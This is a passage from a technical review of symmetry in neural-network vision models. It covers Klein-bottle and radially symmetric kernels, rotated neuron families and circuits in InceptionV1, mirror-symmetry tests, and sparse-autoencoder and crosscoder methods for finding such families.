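Love and colleagues do not compare their kernels with a layer of fixed random kernels, or with frozen samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to trained kernels, a method Trockman and colleagues found useful for setting starting weights. Either comparison would help separate the benefit of the Klein bottle from that of any smooth, oriented kernels.

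### Extending the Klein bottle to video

A video kernel covers a small patch over several frames. To describe such kernels, Love and colleagues first add a third number, $r$, to the two angles of the Klein bottle, so that a pattern can also shift along the direction in which it varies. They then assign a speed to each of the three numbers. At time $t$, the kernel shows the pattern at

$$(\theta_1+tu,\;\theta_2+tv,\;r+tw)$$

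where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are now the three speeds. A speed of 1 for $\theta_1$ gives a rotating edge or line, and a speed of 1 for $r$ gives one that moves sideways. Mathematicians call the space of all positions and speeds the tangent bundle. It has six dimensions in this case, and even a coarse grid of points on it has 1,296 kernels. Love and colleagues therefore used only five families: still patterns, patterns moving in either of two directions, and patterns rotating in either of two directions.

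They put these kernels into the first layer of a 12-layer ResNet and trained it on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human activities. The network reached 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for the same network with an ordinary first layer. Neither network used pretrained weights. The paper's text gives 100 passes over the data for this experiment, but its list of settings gives five.

In a transfer experiment, both networks trained on KTH, a set of simpler clips of actions such as walking, running and boxing, and were tested on the Weizmann videos. The topological network scored about 65% and the ordinary one about 52%. Only 29 Weizmann videos matched the training classes, so the gap amounts to about four videos.

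The gain on UCF-101 is the largest in the study that does not depend on a change of dataset. But the comparison again changes two things, since the first layer becomes both fixed and topological. Kernels that detect moving edges are a sensible choice for recognising actions even without the tangent bundle, and the video experiments include no other fixed kernels.

### Topological networks with uncertainty

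A later paper, *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dayton, Schizas and colleagues, 2025), partly contradicts the claim that these networks cope well when data are scarce or noisy. It reports that the original topological network "struggles in data starvation situations" and when random changes corrupt the training images. Both findings can be true, because a network may beat an ordinary one on small datasets and still perform badly.

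Their remedy is to make some of the weights probabilistic. An ordinary network has one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian network learns a distribution for each. It draws several sets of weights from these distributions and averages their predictions. If the sets give confident but different predictions for an input, the network was probably trained on too little similar data. Dayton and colleagues combine this with fixed circle kernels and pruned circle layers. They also add a term to the training objective that encourages similar outputs for images of the same class.

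They report that the combined network outperforms ordinary, Bayesian and topological networks, particularly with small or noisy training sets, and recognises unfamiliar kinds of images better than an ordinary Bayesian network. The survey chapter *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* is slightly more cautious about calibration (how well the network's confidence matches its accuracy), describing it as comparable to the Bayesian network's.

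The comparison between the combined network and the purely Bayesian one is the most relevant to whether the circle matters. It suggests that the topological layers help, but the gain could come from the circle, the frozen kernels, the pruning or the extra training term, and none of the three baselines separates these possible causes.

### The Klein bottle as a prior

Freezing a kernel prevents the data from correcting it. A prior makes some weights more probable than others before training, but enough data can override it. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* proposes priors concentrated on the Klein bottle.

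Its method uses a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that can also generate new data from points in its compressed space. This space is normally flat. To give it the shape of a Klein bottle, the method draws a random point in a plane and folds the plane onto the bottle, much as winding a line around a circle turns positions on the line into angles. Training works as usual because the folding is smooth almost everywhere.

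The idea has not yet been tried in an image classifier. The researchers first trained the autoencoder on the 3×3 Klein bottle kernels, but found them hard to learn with shallow networks, so they switched to 100,000 artificial images of a circle placed at random on a square whose sides are joined as in a Klein bottle. On these images, the Klein bottle version reconstructed its inputs better than a version with a torus but worse than one with an unrestricted plane. This shows that the method can work on data made to have the right shape, but not that a Klein bottle prior would improve a classifier.

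The case for such priors rests partly on earlier work, cited in the paper, in which LeNet, VGG and ResNet trained faster when their initial filters were drawn from the Gabor family. That result supports priors that favour oriented kernels in general. Comparing a Klein bottle prior with a Gabor prior, and with a Gaussian prior with the same covariance, would test whether the topology adds any benefit.

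### Making every kernel symmetric

The experiments described so far build in a set of kernels that includes rotated copies of each kernel (claim (c)). *GMR-Conv* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite design, in which each kernel is itself symmetric (claim (a)) under rotation by any angle, as nearly as a square grid allows.

Each of their kernels is a sum of concentric rings. The weight at distance $\rho$ from the centre is

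$$K(\rho)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\rho-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

where ring $i$ has radius $\mu_i$ and width $\sigma_i$. Training adjusts the strengths $w_i$ and the widths. The soft edges of the rings reduce the errors that arise from drawing circles on a square grid, and setting the corners of the kernel to zero makes it rounder. A 9×9 kernel needs five strengths instead of 81 separate weights.

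The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained only on upright images. The rotated test set contains each image at 36 angles, ten degrees apart.

| Network | Upright | Rotated | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 87.7% | 38.4% | 64.2% |
| ResNet18 with soft rings | 88.9% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| ResNet18 with an earlier radial design | 82.3% | 46.1% | 69.2% |
| Steerable network, all filters | 94.4% | 62.3% | 84.9% |
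| Steerable network, radial filters only | 75.7% | 56.8% | 68.2% |

Steerable networks build in rotated versions of their filters, so their channels can still distinguish directions. On ImageNet, a ResNet50 with soft rings scored 73.1% on upright images and 69.7% on rotated ones, while the ordinary version scored 74.2% and 28.4%.

These results qualify the earlier experiment by Frija-Altarac and Toews, in which networks with only constant kernels did poorly. A network can evidently classify photographs almost as well as usual even if every spatial kernel is radially symmetric. It can also detect edges, because later layers can combine symmetric measurements. For an image $f$, calculus gives

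$$|\nabla f|^2=\tfrac12\nabla^2(f^2)-f\,\nabla^2 f$$

The left side is the squared strength of an edge. The right side uses only the Laplacian $\nabla^2$, which is a spot detector, plus squaring and multiplication, which layers with ReLUs can approximate. The result does not include the edge's direction, so a network of this kind can detect an edge without determining which way it runs.

Restricting the steerable network to radial filters, which discard direction, lowered its accuracy on upright images by almost 19 percentage points, although it also cut the number of parameters from 10.8 to 2.9 million. The ring network avoids much of this loss, and the soft rings are only part of the reason. A version with hard-edged rings and square corners scored 66.2% on rotated images, compared with 46.1% for the earlier radial design. The ring networks also use kernels up to 9×9 and shrink their feature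 maps by averaging rather than with strided kernels. Either change may account for much of the improvement.

Training on rotated images is a strong alternative. An ordinary ResNet18 trained on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images scored 86.2% on the rotated test set, more than the ring network scored without such training. On NCT-CRC, a set of microscope images of tissue with no natural upright position, the ring network scored 95.2% on rotated images, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary network trained on rotations. Built-in symmetry therefore helps most where the direction of a pattern carries no information. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint can limit what a network represents, and they plan to add a module that encodes local orientation.

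## Which features come in rotated copies, and how are they wired together?

Networks also learn transformed copies of features when nobody builds the symmetry in. The most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Olah and colleagues found many neurons in it that detect the same pattern as another neuron, but in a different orientation, size or colour. A neuron here is one output channel of a layer, which responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears in the image. Studying neurons also shows which channels each kernel connects, information that the mean kernel and the cloud of kernels both leave out.

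### Families of neurons

Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. Some patterns look the same again after less than a full turn:

| Neurons | Smallest turn that restores the pattern |
|---|---|
| Curve detectors | 360° |
| High-low frequency detectors | 360° |
| Edge and line detectors | 180° |
| Hatched-texture detectors | 90° |

A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side and coarse or smooth texture on the other, for example where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. Unlike $E_0$, the edge detectors in the table respond whichever side of the edge is dark, so rotating them by a half turn leaves them unchanged.

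Layer mixed3b contains ten curve detectors, which Olah and colleagues describe with a group of ten rotations. Turning the image 36 degrees about a point passes the activity there from each detector to the next. This is claim (d) with an exchange of channels, and it can hold only approximately because, apart from the identity, the half turn is the only one of the ten rotations that also belongs to D4.

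Colour-contrast detectors vary in two ways at once. Each responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Take a detector for green on the left and purple on the right. A half turn puts purple on the left, and so does moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel:

$$(\text{hue}+180^\circ,\ \text{orientation})=(\text{hue},\ \text{orientation}+180^\circ)$$

Eight hues and eight orientations therefore give 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors. The Klein bottle also arose from describing each feature twice, but in that case one of the two angles reversed direction. The ideal colour-contrast detectors have no such reversal, so they form a torus.

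In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common than mirrored pairs. Olah and colleagues show detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, for S-curves and their mirror images, and for a person beside an animal in either order. This may be because a neuron in a middle layer covers more of the image, and whole photographed scenes are nearly symmetric only from left to right.

They also include looser families, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted dogs. No rotation or reflection turns one of these detectors into the other, so the mathematical definition of equivariance doesn't strictly apply. Some of the stricter families are missing copies.

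### Turning the image in front of a curve detector

Neurons can look like rotated copies of each other without behaving like them, so in *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested how the ten curve detectors in mixed3b respond to rotation. They rotated photographs that strongly excite one of the detectors and recorded the responses of all ten. Each neuron's response peaked at its own preferred orientation and fell off on either side in a bell shape, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose.

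They then drew artificial curves so that they could vary orientation and radius separately. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so even a genuine copy may respond differently if the drawing is rotated slightly imperfectly.

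Drawings do not show what a neuron usually responds to. Cammarata therefore labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, for one of the ten neurons. The labels were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated image and opposing curve. Strong activations almost always meant a curve, but strong activations are very rare. To take both facts into account, Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation level $a$ by its frequency $p(a)$. If $q(a)$ is the share of images at that level with a curve or an imperfect curve, then

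$$\frac{\sum_a a\,p(a)\,q(a)}{\sum_a a\,p(a)}\approx0.55$$

Curves account for just over half of the neuron's total activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When they traced activations back to the previous layer, they found faint curves that the labels had missed. But only one person labelled the images, and only for one neuron. The other nine neurons may be more or less selective.

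The ten detectors cover the circle of angles unevenly, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side. Neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill the gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve features there using a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned features. Curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b have a weak second response 180 degrees from the main one, which the mixed3b detectors lack.

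### One condition, three kinds of circuit

These tests concern responses. To explain how the copies arise, Olah and colleagues look at the weights between neurons, which approximately satisfy

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are neurons at particular positions, so $T$ changes the position as well as the channel. Written for whole kernels, this is the condition from the first section. It takes three forms, depending on whether the transformation changes the input neuron, the output neuron or both:

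| Circuit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Invariant to equivariant | $K_{a\to T(b)}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |
| Equivariant to invariant | $K_{T(a)\to b}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |
| Equivariant to equivariant | $K_{T(a)\to T(b)}=T\,K_{a\to b}$ |

The high-low frequency detectors illustrate the first form. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. Their strongest incoming weights all come from the same two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. As a check, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large set of weights by a few groups of channels, each with one spatial pattern. The factorisation recovered the same two groups. On artificial textures, both groups responded to how fine the texture was, and its orientation had little effect.

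The inputs thus have almost no direction of their own. A detector's direction comes from where its weights sit:

$$K_{\text{fine}\to\theta}\approx R_\theta S,\qquad K_{\text{coarse}\to\theta}\approx-R_\theta S$$

$S$ is a grid with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, and $R_\theta$ rotates it by angle $\theta$. The weights resemble the Sobel filter, and the circuit detects edges in texture much as that filter detects edges in brightness.

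InceptionV1 passes the signals into mixed3a through a small number of channels, which may be why the two groups separate so clearly. But the same factorisation gave similar groups in networks without this bottleneck.

The second form does the reverse, combining rotated or mirrored copies of a detector into one that responds to all their orientations. A detector for a green spot on a purple background needs to find a boundary between the two colours on every side of the spot, and each colour-contrast detector finds it on one side. The weights rotate to match the orientation of each contrast detector, and their combined input makes the spot detector respond however the image is turned. Olah and colleagues point out that this is the weight pattern of the high-low circuit with inputs and outputs exchanged. Curve detectors combine into circle detectors in the same way, and detectors for left-facing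 and right-facing dog heads combine into one for both.

Invariance can also be partial. In mixed3b, a detector for vertical boundaries between objects is strongly excited by high-low frequency detectors with the fine texture on either the left or the right, so copies half a turn apart are interchangeable as its inputs. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the high-low family, eight help detect boundaries.

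*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) provides independent evidence for circuits of the second form. Its method removes weights from a network while preserving one neuron's response to chosen images. In a detector of concentric circles, the responses to arcs at different rotations depended on separate sets of weights, while the responses to arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared a set, as expected if the detector adds up oriented parts. The experiment does not show whether the separate sets are rotated copies of one another.

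### Four early curves and four late ones

In the third form both ends turn. Olah and colleagues chose four early curve detectors and four later ones, each set spaced at 90 degrees, which gives 16 kernels. Let $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ be the kernels from the early detector at 0 degrees to the later ones at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and let $T$ be a quarter turn. The condition then determines the other twelve kernels. In this grid each row is an early detector and each column a later one:

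$$\begin{pmatrix}A&B&C&D\\TD&TA&TB&TC\\T^2C&T^2D&T^2A&T^2B\\T^3B&T^3C&T^3D&T^3A\end{pmatrix}$$

For example, the kernel between the two detectors at 90 degrees must be $A$ rotated by 90 degrees, because both neurons have rotated by that amount. The choice of template depends only on the difference between the two orientations.

InceptionV1 shows this pattern for the kernels on the diagonal and for those between opposite orientations. Each early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation, along the tangent of the curve, and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The excitatory and inhibitory weights both rotate with the orientation. This symmetry leaves four kernels to understand instead of 16. An ideal curve is also its own mirror image, so if the weights respect reflection too, $D$ is the mirror image of $B$ and only three remain.

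Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. They show the kernels as pictures, without a number for how closely the copies match. One could compute

$$\frac{\lVert K_{T(a)\to T(b)}-T\,K_{a\to b}\rVert}{\lVert K_{a\to b}\rVert}$$

for every pair of curve detectors related by a quarter turn, not just the clearest. The result would be 0 for perfect copies and about 1.4 for unrelated kernels of equal length.

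*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a different test, in which the researchers set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. In their account of the algorithm, edge detectors combine into lines, and lines and small curves combine into larger curves. Each step places positive weights along the tangent of the new shape and repeats this pattern at every orientation. The hand-built neurons responded roughly like those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations.

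Building the circuit by hand is a demanding test of whether anyone understands it, because it involves around 50,000 parameters. The result supports using one template per family, at least for drawn curves. The hand-built neurons do not handle colour and texture as the learned ones do, and the learned copies could differ from one another in those respects.

### Where treating copies as identical misleads

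Two families of ten evenly spaced detectors each are connected by 100 kernels, which the condition reduces to ten templates. But someone who reads only one template and infers the others from it will miss the exceptions among them.

Gaps are one example. No neuron responds fully to a curve whose angle falls between those of two widely spaced detectors, although the description "ten rotated curve detectors" suggests that some neuron responds fully at any angle. Wiring can be irregular too. One neuron that feeds the high-low frequency detectors responds to contrasts in texture, so it has a direction of its own and its weights should follow the third form. But in the connection that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines, it acts like any other detector of fine texture.

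A neuron's appearance can also suggest a family of rotated copies that doesn't exist. One neuron in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues conclude that it is better described as detecting tilted circles in three dimensions. A reader who grouped it with the curve detectors might look for copies at all angles, although cups and pans rarely appear on their sides.

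### Do other networks have these families?

Nearly all the wiring described so far comes from InceptionV1, an old network. Olah and colleagues report some equivariance in every model they studied that was trained on natural images, but they give no counts. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* shows high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, 29% to 33% of the way through each network, and each family covers all directions. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, the candidate detectors cover only three of the four main directions.

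Bökman and Kahl made a more systematic check, which does not depend on anyone choosing neurons. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, test whether an entire network satisfies the condition for left-right reflection:

1. Mirror every kernel in the network.
2. Reorder the channels of the mirrored network to match those of the original as closely as possible, judging by their activations.
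3. Average the weights of the two networks, rescale each channel to restore its usual range of activity, and measure the accuracy.

If every neuron is symmetric or has a mirrored partner with matching connections, the original and mirrored networks are the same after step 2, so averaging them changes nothing. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy, compared with the mean accuracy of the original and mirrored networks. The VGG11 networks classify CIFAR-10 and the ResNets classify ImageNet.

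| Network and training | Accuracy | Loss after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, no flipped images | 87.9% | 5.0% |
| VGG11, flipped images | 90.1% | 4.0% |
| VGG11, penalty for changing its output under a flip | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| VGG11, mirror symmetry built in | 89.9% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50, older recipe | 76.1% | 3.8% |
| ResNet50, newer recipe | 80.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet50, older recipe with penalty | 75.4% | 0.5% |
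| ResNet50, four self-supervised methods | 68–75% | 8–17% |

Averaging two separately trained ResNet50s lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, according to earlier work that Bökman and Kahl cite. Averaging one with its own mirrored version lowers accuracy by 2.9 points for the older training recipe and 4.4 for the newer. Ordinary supervised networks therefore come fairly close to having a mirrored partner for every feature, with matching connections.

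The self-supervised networks fit less well, even though their training, like SimCLR's, rewards them for producing similar features for an image and its mirror image. Three of the four had outputs that changed less under a flip than those of either ordinary supervised ResNet. Here again, more invariant outputs did not come with more symmetric inner layers. Bökman and Kahl describe how this can happen. If every image contains an important feature in several orientations, a network can detect it in only one of them and still give the same answer when the image is rotated.

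Bökman and Kahl's theory also explains why equivariance in such networks takes the form of copied neurons. They show that if an invertible linear transformation of the channels has a counterpart after the ReLU, it can only exchange channels and multiply them by positive numbers, because the ReLU cuts off each channel separately at zero. A perfect partner may therefore respond more strongly or weakly than the original. The matching in step 2 does not allow for these differences, and it sometimes pairs channels wrongly even in networks with built-in partners, so the losses in the table may overstate the asymmetry.

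The argument from random starting weights shows that a network and its mirrored version are equally likely results of training, if mirrored images are equally common. It does not show that any single network is symmetric, but Bökman and Kahl offer a possible link. Entezari and colleagues have conjectured that most networks trained on the same task are nearly interchangeable once their channels are reordered. If so, a network must nearly match its own mirrored version after reordering, which means that each neuron is nearly symmetric or has a nearly mirrored partner. The conjecture is unproven, and the 20-point loss for separate ResNets shows that current methods do not find such a close match.

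The experiment covers only flips. Bökman and Kahl note that their reasoning extends to quarter turns when the data have that symmetry, which photographs do not. Repeating the experiment with rotated kernels, one layer at a time, would show how representative the families in InceptionV1's early layers are of those layers as a whole.

*Structure is in the zoom* (2026) compares a plain convolutional network with one that applies the same layers to all four quarter-turn rotations of a digit image. In both networks, the share of feature variation that depends systematically on rotation rose with depth, from under 1% to about 9%. Between 97% and 99% of this rotation-dependent variation repeated after a half turn. Pen strokes have an orientation but hardly a direction, so these features resemble InceptionV1's line detectors more than its curve detectors.

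Vision transformers have curve detectors too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to extract features and then repeats the curve test. Each curve feature in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together they covered all angles. The finding about responses therefore extends to a different architecture, but the paper does not test whether the weights that produce the features also repeat.

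### Forcing neurons into 16 rotations

If the families reflect what image recognition requires, a network with built-in rotated copies should learn the same features. Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant under rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the rotated half learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families: curve detectors, object boundaries, fur that parts in a particular direction, and "divots", which are sharp curves that stick out.

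Because the design guarantees the copies, the only evidence is which features filled the rotated half. Olah and colleagues regard this as a successful prediction. However, they matched the features by eye and present the clearest families. Counting how many families in each network have a counterpart in the other would strengthen the comparison.

They called the model's test accuracy "abysmal" and did not try to tune it. So the experiment does not show whether forced symmetry reduces accuracy, and features in a poor classifier may differ from those in a good one. Later networks suggest that the constraint need not reduce accuracy. In the table above, the VGG11 with built-in mirror symmetry has half as many parameters as the ordinary one (4.6 million instead of 9.2 million), and its accuracy is within 0.2 percentage points. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) builds the same symmetry into larger networks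 of three modern types, including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, and reports comparable or better ImageNet accuracy with half the computation. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (Ông and Bökman, 2026) covers rotations as well as reflections and reports preliminary gains in accuracy at equal numbers of parameters.

Olah and colleagues also suggest that the natural families could help designers choose which symmetry to build into each layer. Bökman and Kahl's experiments give this limited support. They built mirror symmetry into only the first two layers of VGG11 and added the penalty for changing the output under a flip after the first fifth of training. This network reached 91.5%, the best result in their comparison, while an ordinary VGG11 with the same late penalty reached 90.2%. Without the penalty, both designs reached about 90%.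 Their unconstrained networks had learned a mixture of symmetric neurons and mirrored pairs, but in preliminary attempts, building in such a mixture worked no better than building in pairs alone.

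## Can symmetric families be found without inspecting every neuron?

Olah and colleagues found the families in InceptionV1 largely by looking at neurons one at a time. This is slow, and it works best when each neuron detects one thing. Many neurons detect more than one. Some respond to several unrelated patterns, and the double curve detectors respond to curves in two very different orientations. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

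### Features as directions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one for curves at 0 degrees and one for curves at 90 degrees, and a curve at 45 degrees activates each with a strength of 0.71. The layer then represents three orientations, but inspecting the neurons separately won't reveal a detector for the 45-degree curve.

A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations. For the list $x$ of a layer's activations at one position in the image, it finds

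$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad f_i\ge0$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$, which favours explanations with few active features.

In the example, describing the curve at 45 degrees with the two neurons' own directions incurs a penalty of $0.71+0.71=1.41$. A third direction of length 1, halfway between them, reduces the penalty to 1, so the autoencoder benefits from learning it. A fourth direction at 22.5 degrees would also help, but it would only reduce the penalty for curves at that angle from 1.08 to 1. How finely an autoencoder divides the circle of orientations therefore depends on its size and its penalty as well as on the network.

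### The missing curve detectors

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* used an autoencoder to look for features in the gaps between the ten curve neurons of mixed3b. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as neurons and covered only the part of mixed3b with 5×5 kernels, where most of the curve neurons are. Training used five billion activations from ImageNet photographs and favoured positions with strong activity, because plain backgrounds produce very little.

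The paper then uses drawn curves of different orientations and radii to test what the new features detect. Some features closely match the known neurons, while others respond to orientations in several of the gaps. The paper shows only a selection of these features and does not count them or measure how much of the circle remains uncovered.

It also examines a double curve neuron, which the autoencoder split into three main features, one for each curve and one for both. In autoencoders with a higher penalty, the strongest response of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose, so the double feature may be a flaw in the autoencoder and not something the network represents. Another neuron, which responds to boundaries and prefers those with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

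These are chosen examples from a self-described "very early report". They show that the layer has information about curves in the gaps, but not that it has a separate unit for each new feature. Even without such units, a dictionary eight times as large would divide a continuous range of orientations more finely. An autoencoder for one part of one layer can also miss features that extend beyond it, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers.

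### How a group crosscoder works

An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without indicating which are rotated copies of one another. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, adds this information during training. The method has five steps:

1. Make 32 versions of a photograph: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, and a mirrored version of each.
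2. Run InceptionV1 on every version and record the activations of mixed3b at one point, following that point as the image turns. The points come from a central disc, to avoid effects at the image's edges.
3. Compute the feature strengths from the untransformed image alone. If $x_0$ is its activation, $f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_ex_0+b_e)$.
4. Predict the activations for all 32 versions, joined into one long list $x$, from these strengths: $\hat x=W_df+b_d$.
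5. Adjust the weights to minimise the average over the training data of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Here $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_d$. It has 32 blocks, one per version of the image. If feature $i$ is active in the original photograph, block $g$ gives the feature's contribution to the layer's activity after transformation $g$.

The encoder receives only the untransformed image, so each feature still corresponds to a pattern in a particular orientation. Researchers can also synthesise an image that excites the feature without processing 32 versions of the image at every step.

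### A small case with four rotations

Suppose there are only four rotations and no reflections. The layer has four curve directions $c_0,c_{90},c_{180},c_{270}$, two line directions $l_0,l_{90}$ and one spot direction $s$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A perfect crosscoder would then learn these vectors:

| Feature | Image at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Smallest turn that restores it |
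|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve at 0° | $c_0$ | $c_{90}$ | $c_{180}$ | $c_{270}$ | 360° |
| Curve at 90° | $c_{90}$ | $c_{180}$ | $c_{270}$ | $c_0$ | 360° |
| Line at 0° | $l_0$ | $l_{90}$ | $l_0$ | $l_{90}$ | 180° |
| Spot | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | $s$ | 90° |

Comparing blocks within a row shows the symmetry of a single feature. The first block of the line feature has a cosine similarity of 1 with the third block and 0 with the second and fourth, so the feature matches itself after a half turn. The first block of a curve feature matches none of the others, so the feature matches itself only after a full turn.

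Comparing rows reveals families. The two curve features have a cosine similarity of 0 as they stand, because no block matches the one below it. If the blocks of the first curve feature move one place to the left, with the first block going to the end, the two rows become identical. Gorton therefore defines the similarity of two features as the best match over all transformations:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g\in G}\cos(d_i,\,g\,d_j)$$

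In the full 32-block vector, a rotation cyclically shifts the 16 rotated blocks and, separately, the 16 mirrored blocks. A reflection swaps these two halves and reverses the order of the blocks in each, so reflecting twice restores the original vector. The paper describes reversing only one half, which cannot be right because doing that twice does not restore the vector. If the code follows the printed description, mirrored pairs will appear less similar than they are. This should matter little for curves, since a mirrored curve is also a rotated one, but it could separate an S-curve from its mirror image.

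### What the crosscoder found

In mixed3b, the similarities between blocks followed the same pattern as in the small case. Curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree rotation, while a line feature also matched itself after 180 degrees.

Gorton looked for families by plotting the features with UMAP, which arranges points on a plane so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The clusters largely corresponded to the families Olah and colleagues had identified by hand. One cluster contained both divots and corners, ordered roughly from rounded to angular. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct clusters.

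The comparison between the crosscoder and the ordinary autoencoder changes both the training and the similarity measure. The plot compares the crosscoder's features with a similarity that ignores orientation, but compares the ordinary features without adjusting for orientation. An appendix describes an earlier approach that would help separate the two effects by measuring how an ordinary autoencoder's features respond to every transformed image, then finding the best match over all transformations. The paper does not include results from this approach.

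The method itself also produces some of the agreement between rotated features. Rotating a photograph shifts its list of 32 activations, whatever the network computes. If a pattern is equally common at every angle, features that detect it at two different angles will have decoder vectors that are shifted copies of each other, even in a network without orderly circuits. A high $S_{ij}$ then shows that the layer distinguishes the pattern at both angles, but does not show whether the weights behind the two features are rotated copies. Training a crosscoder on an untrained network would show how much clustering this effect produces alone. Comparing blocks within one feature avoids this problem, because a line feature can match itself after a half turn only if the layer responds similarly to the image before and after the turn.

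The evidence comes from one layer of one network, and the clusters were judged by eye. UMAP's settings can also change how far apart the groups look. A stronger test would be to label the features by hand without knowing their clusters, then measure how often the labels match the clusters. Reporting the length of each block would also help, since cosine similarity gives a block that predicts almost nothing the same weight as one that predicts a lot.

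The main restriction is that someone has to choose the transformations before training. A crosscoder trained on rotations and reflections cannot discover that two features differ only in size or colour. Gorton suggests adding scaling or hue rotations. Colour would be a reasonable choice, since image models represent colours on smooth surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness, according to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*.

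### Topological analysis of learned features

Topological methods do not require choosing a group. Persistent homology can detect a loop of features whether it comes from rotation, hue or the days of the week, but it cannot be used to identify which of these produced the loop. Most attempts to apply these methods to sparse-autoencoder features have involved language models.

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts this work with the earlier study of VGG16, where Mapper revealed a circle directly in the weights. In language models, the raw weights or activations gave only limited insight, so the researchers first needed a sparse autoencoder. One likely reason is that the nine weights of a 3×3 kernel form a small picture, while a weight vector in a language model has hundreds of coordinates with no spatial arrangement.

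The researchers applied a variant of Mapper to features that OpenAI had extracted from GPT-2-small, an early language model. They labelled each part of the graph with the words that most often activated its features. In one part, three neighbouring groups progress from phrases for abstract relations, such as "attributed to", through verbs such as "connect" and "belong", to more explicit forms such as "in conjunction with". This order is plausible, but the researchers added the labels after building the graph, and the article doesn't compare them with labels from a random arrangement. No transformation turns one group into the next, so the groups form a looser kind of family than the rotated curves.

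A more specific target is the circle that Engels and colleagues found in 2024, on which GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order. They found it by looking at many plots. *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* tries to automate the search:

1. Group the features whose directions have high cosine similarity.
2. For each group, collect words that activate its features, and reconstruct the model's activations from those features alone.
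3. Reduce the resulting cloud of points to its 20 main dimensions and compute the persistence of its loops.
4. Give the cloud a ring score, which is high if one loop lasts much longer than the others relative to the cloud's size.

The search did not recover the circle of weekdays. One high-scoring group contained the beginnings of truncated texts, many starting with the letter E, and its barcode had three prominent loops instead of one. The post attributes the failure to its sample of only a million words and word fragments, and to using a ready-made autoencoder, whereas Engels and colleagues trained their own.

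The post describes calculating its p-values, which look better than these results, from the scores of the groups themselves. A low value therefore means that a group scores highly compared with other groups, not that its loop is longer than random data would produce. The post also acknowledges that the method misses families without a loop, and that the ring score suits shapes with one dominant loop. Three equally strong circles, for example, would score poorly.

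### How autoencoders break up a continuous family

Grouping features by similar directions can also split a family before the topological analysis begins. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways an autoencoder can represent a continuous range, such as all the orientations of a curve. It can use a small set of features that together span the whole range and are active throughout it, or it can tile the range with features that each cover a short stretch. They found that in practice autoencoders mix the two inefficiently, with many redundant features covering overlapping parts of the range.

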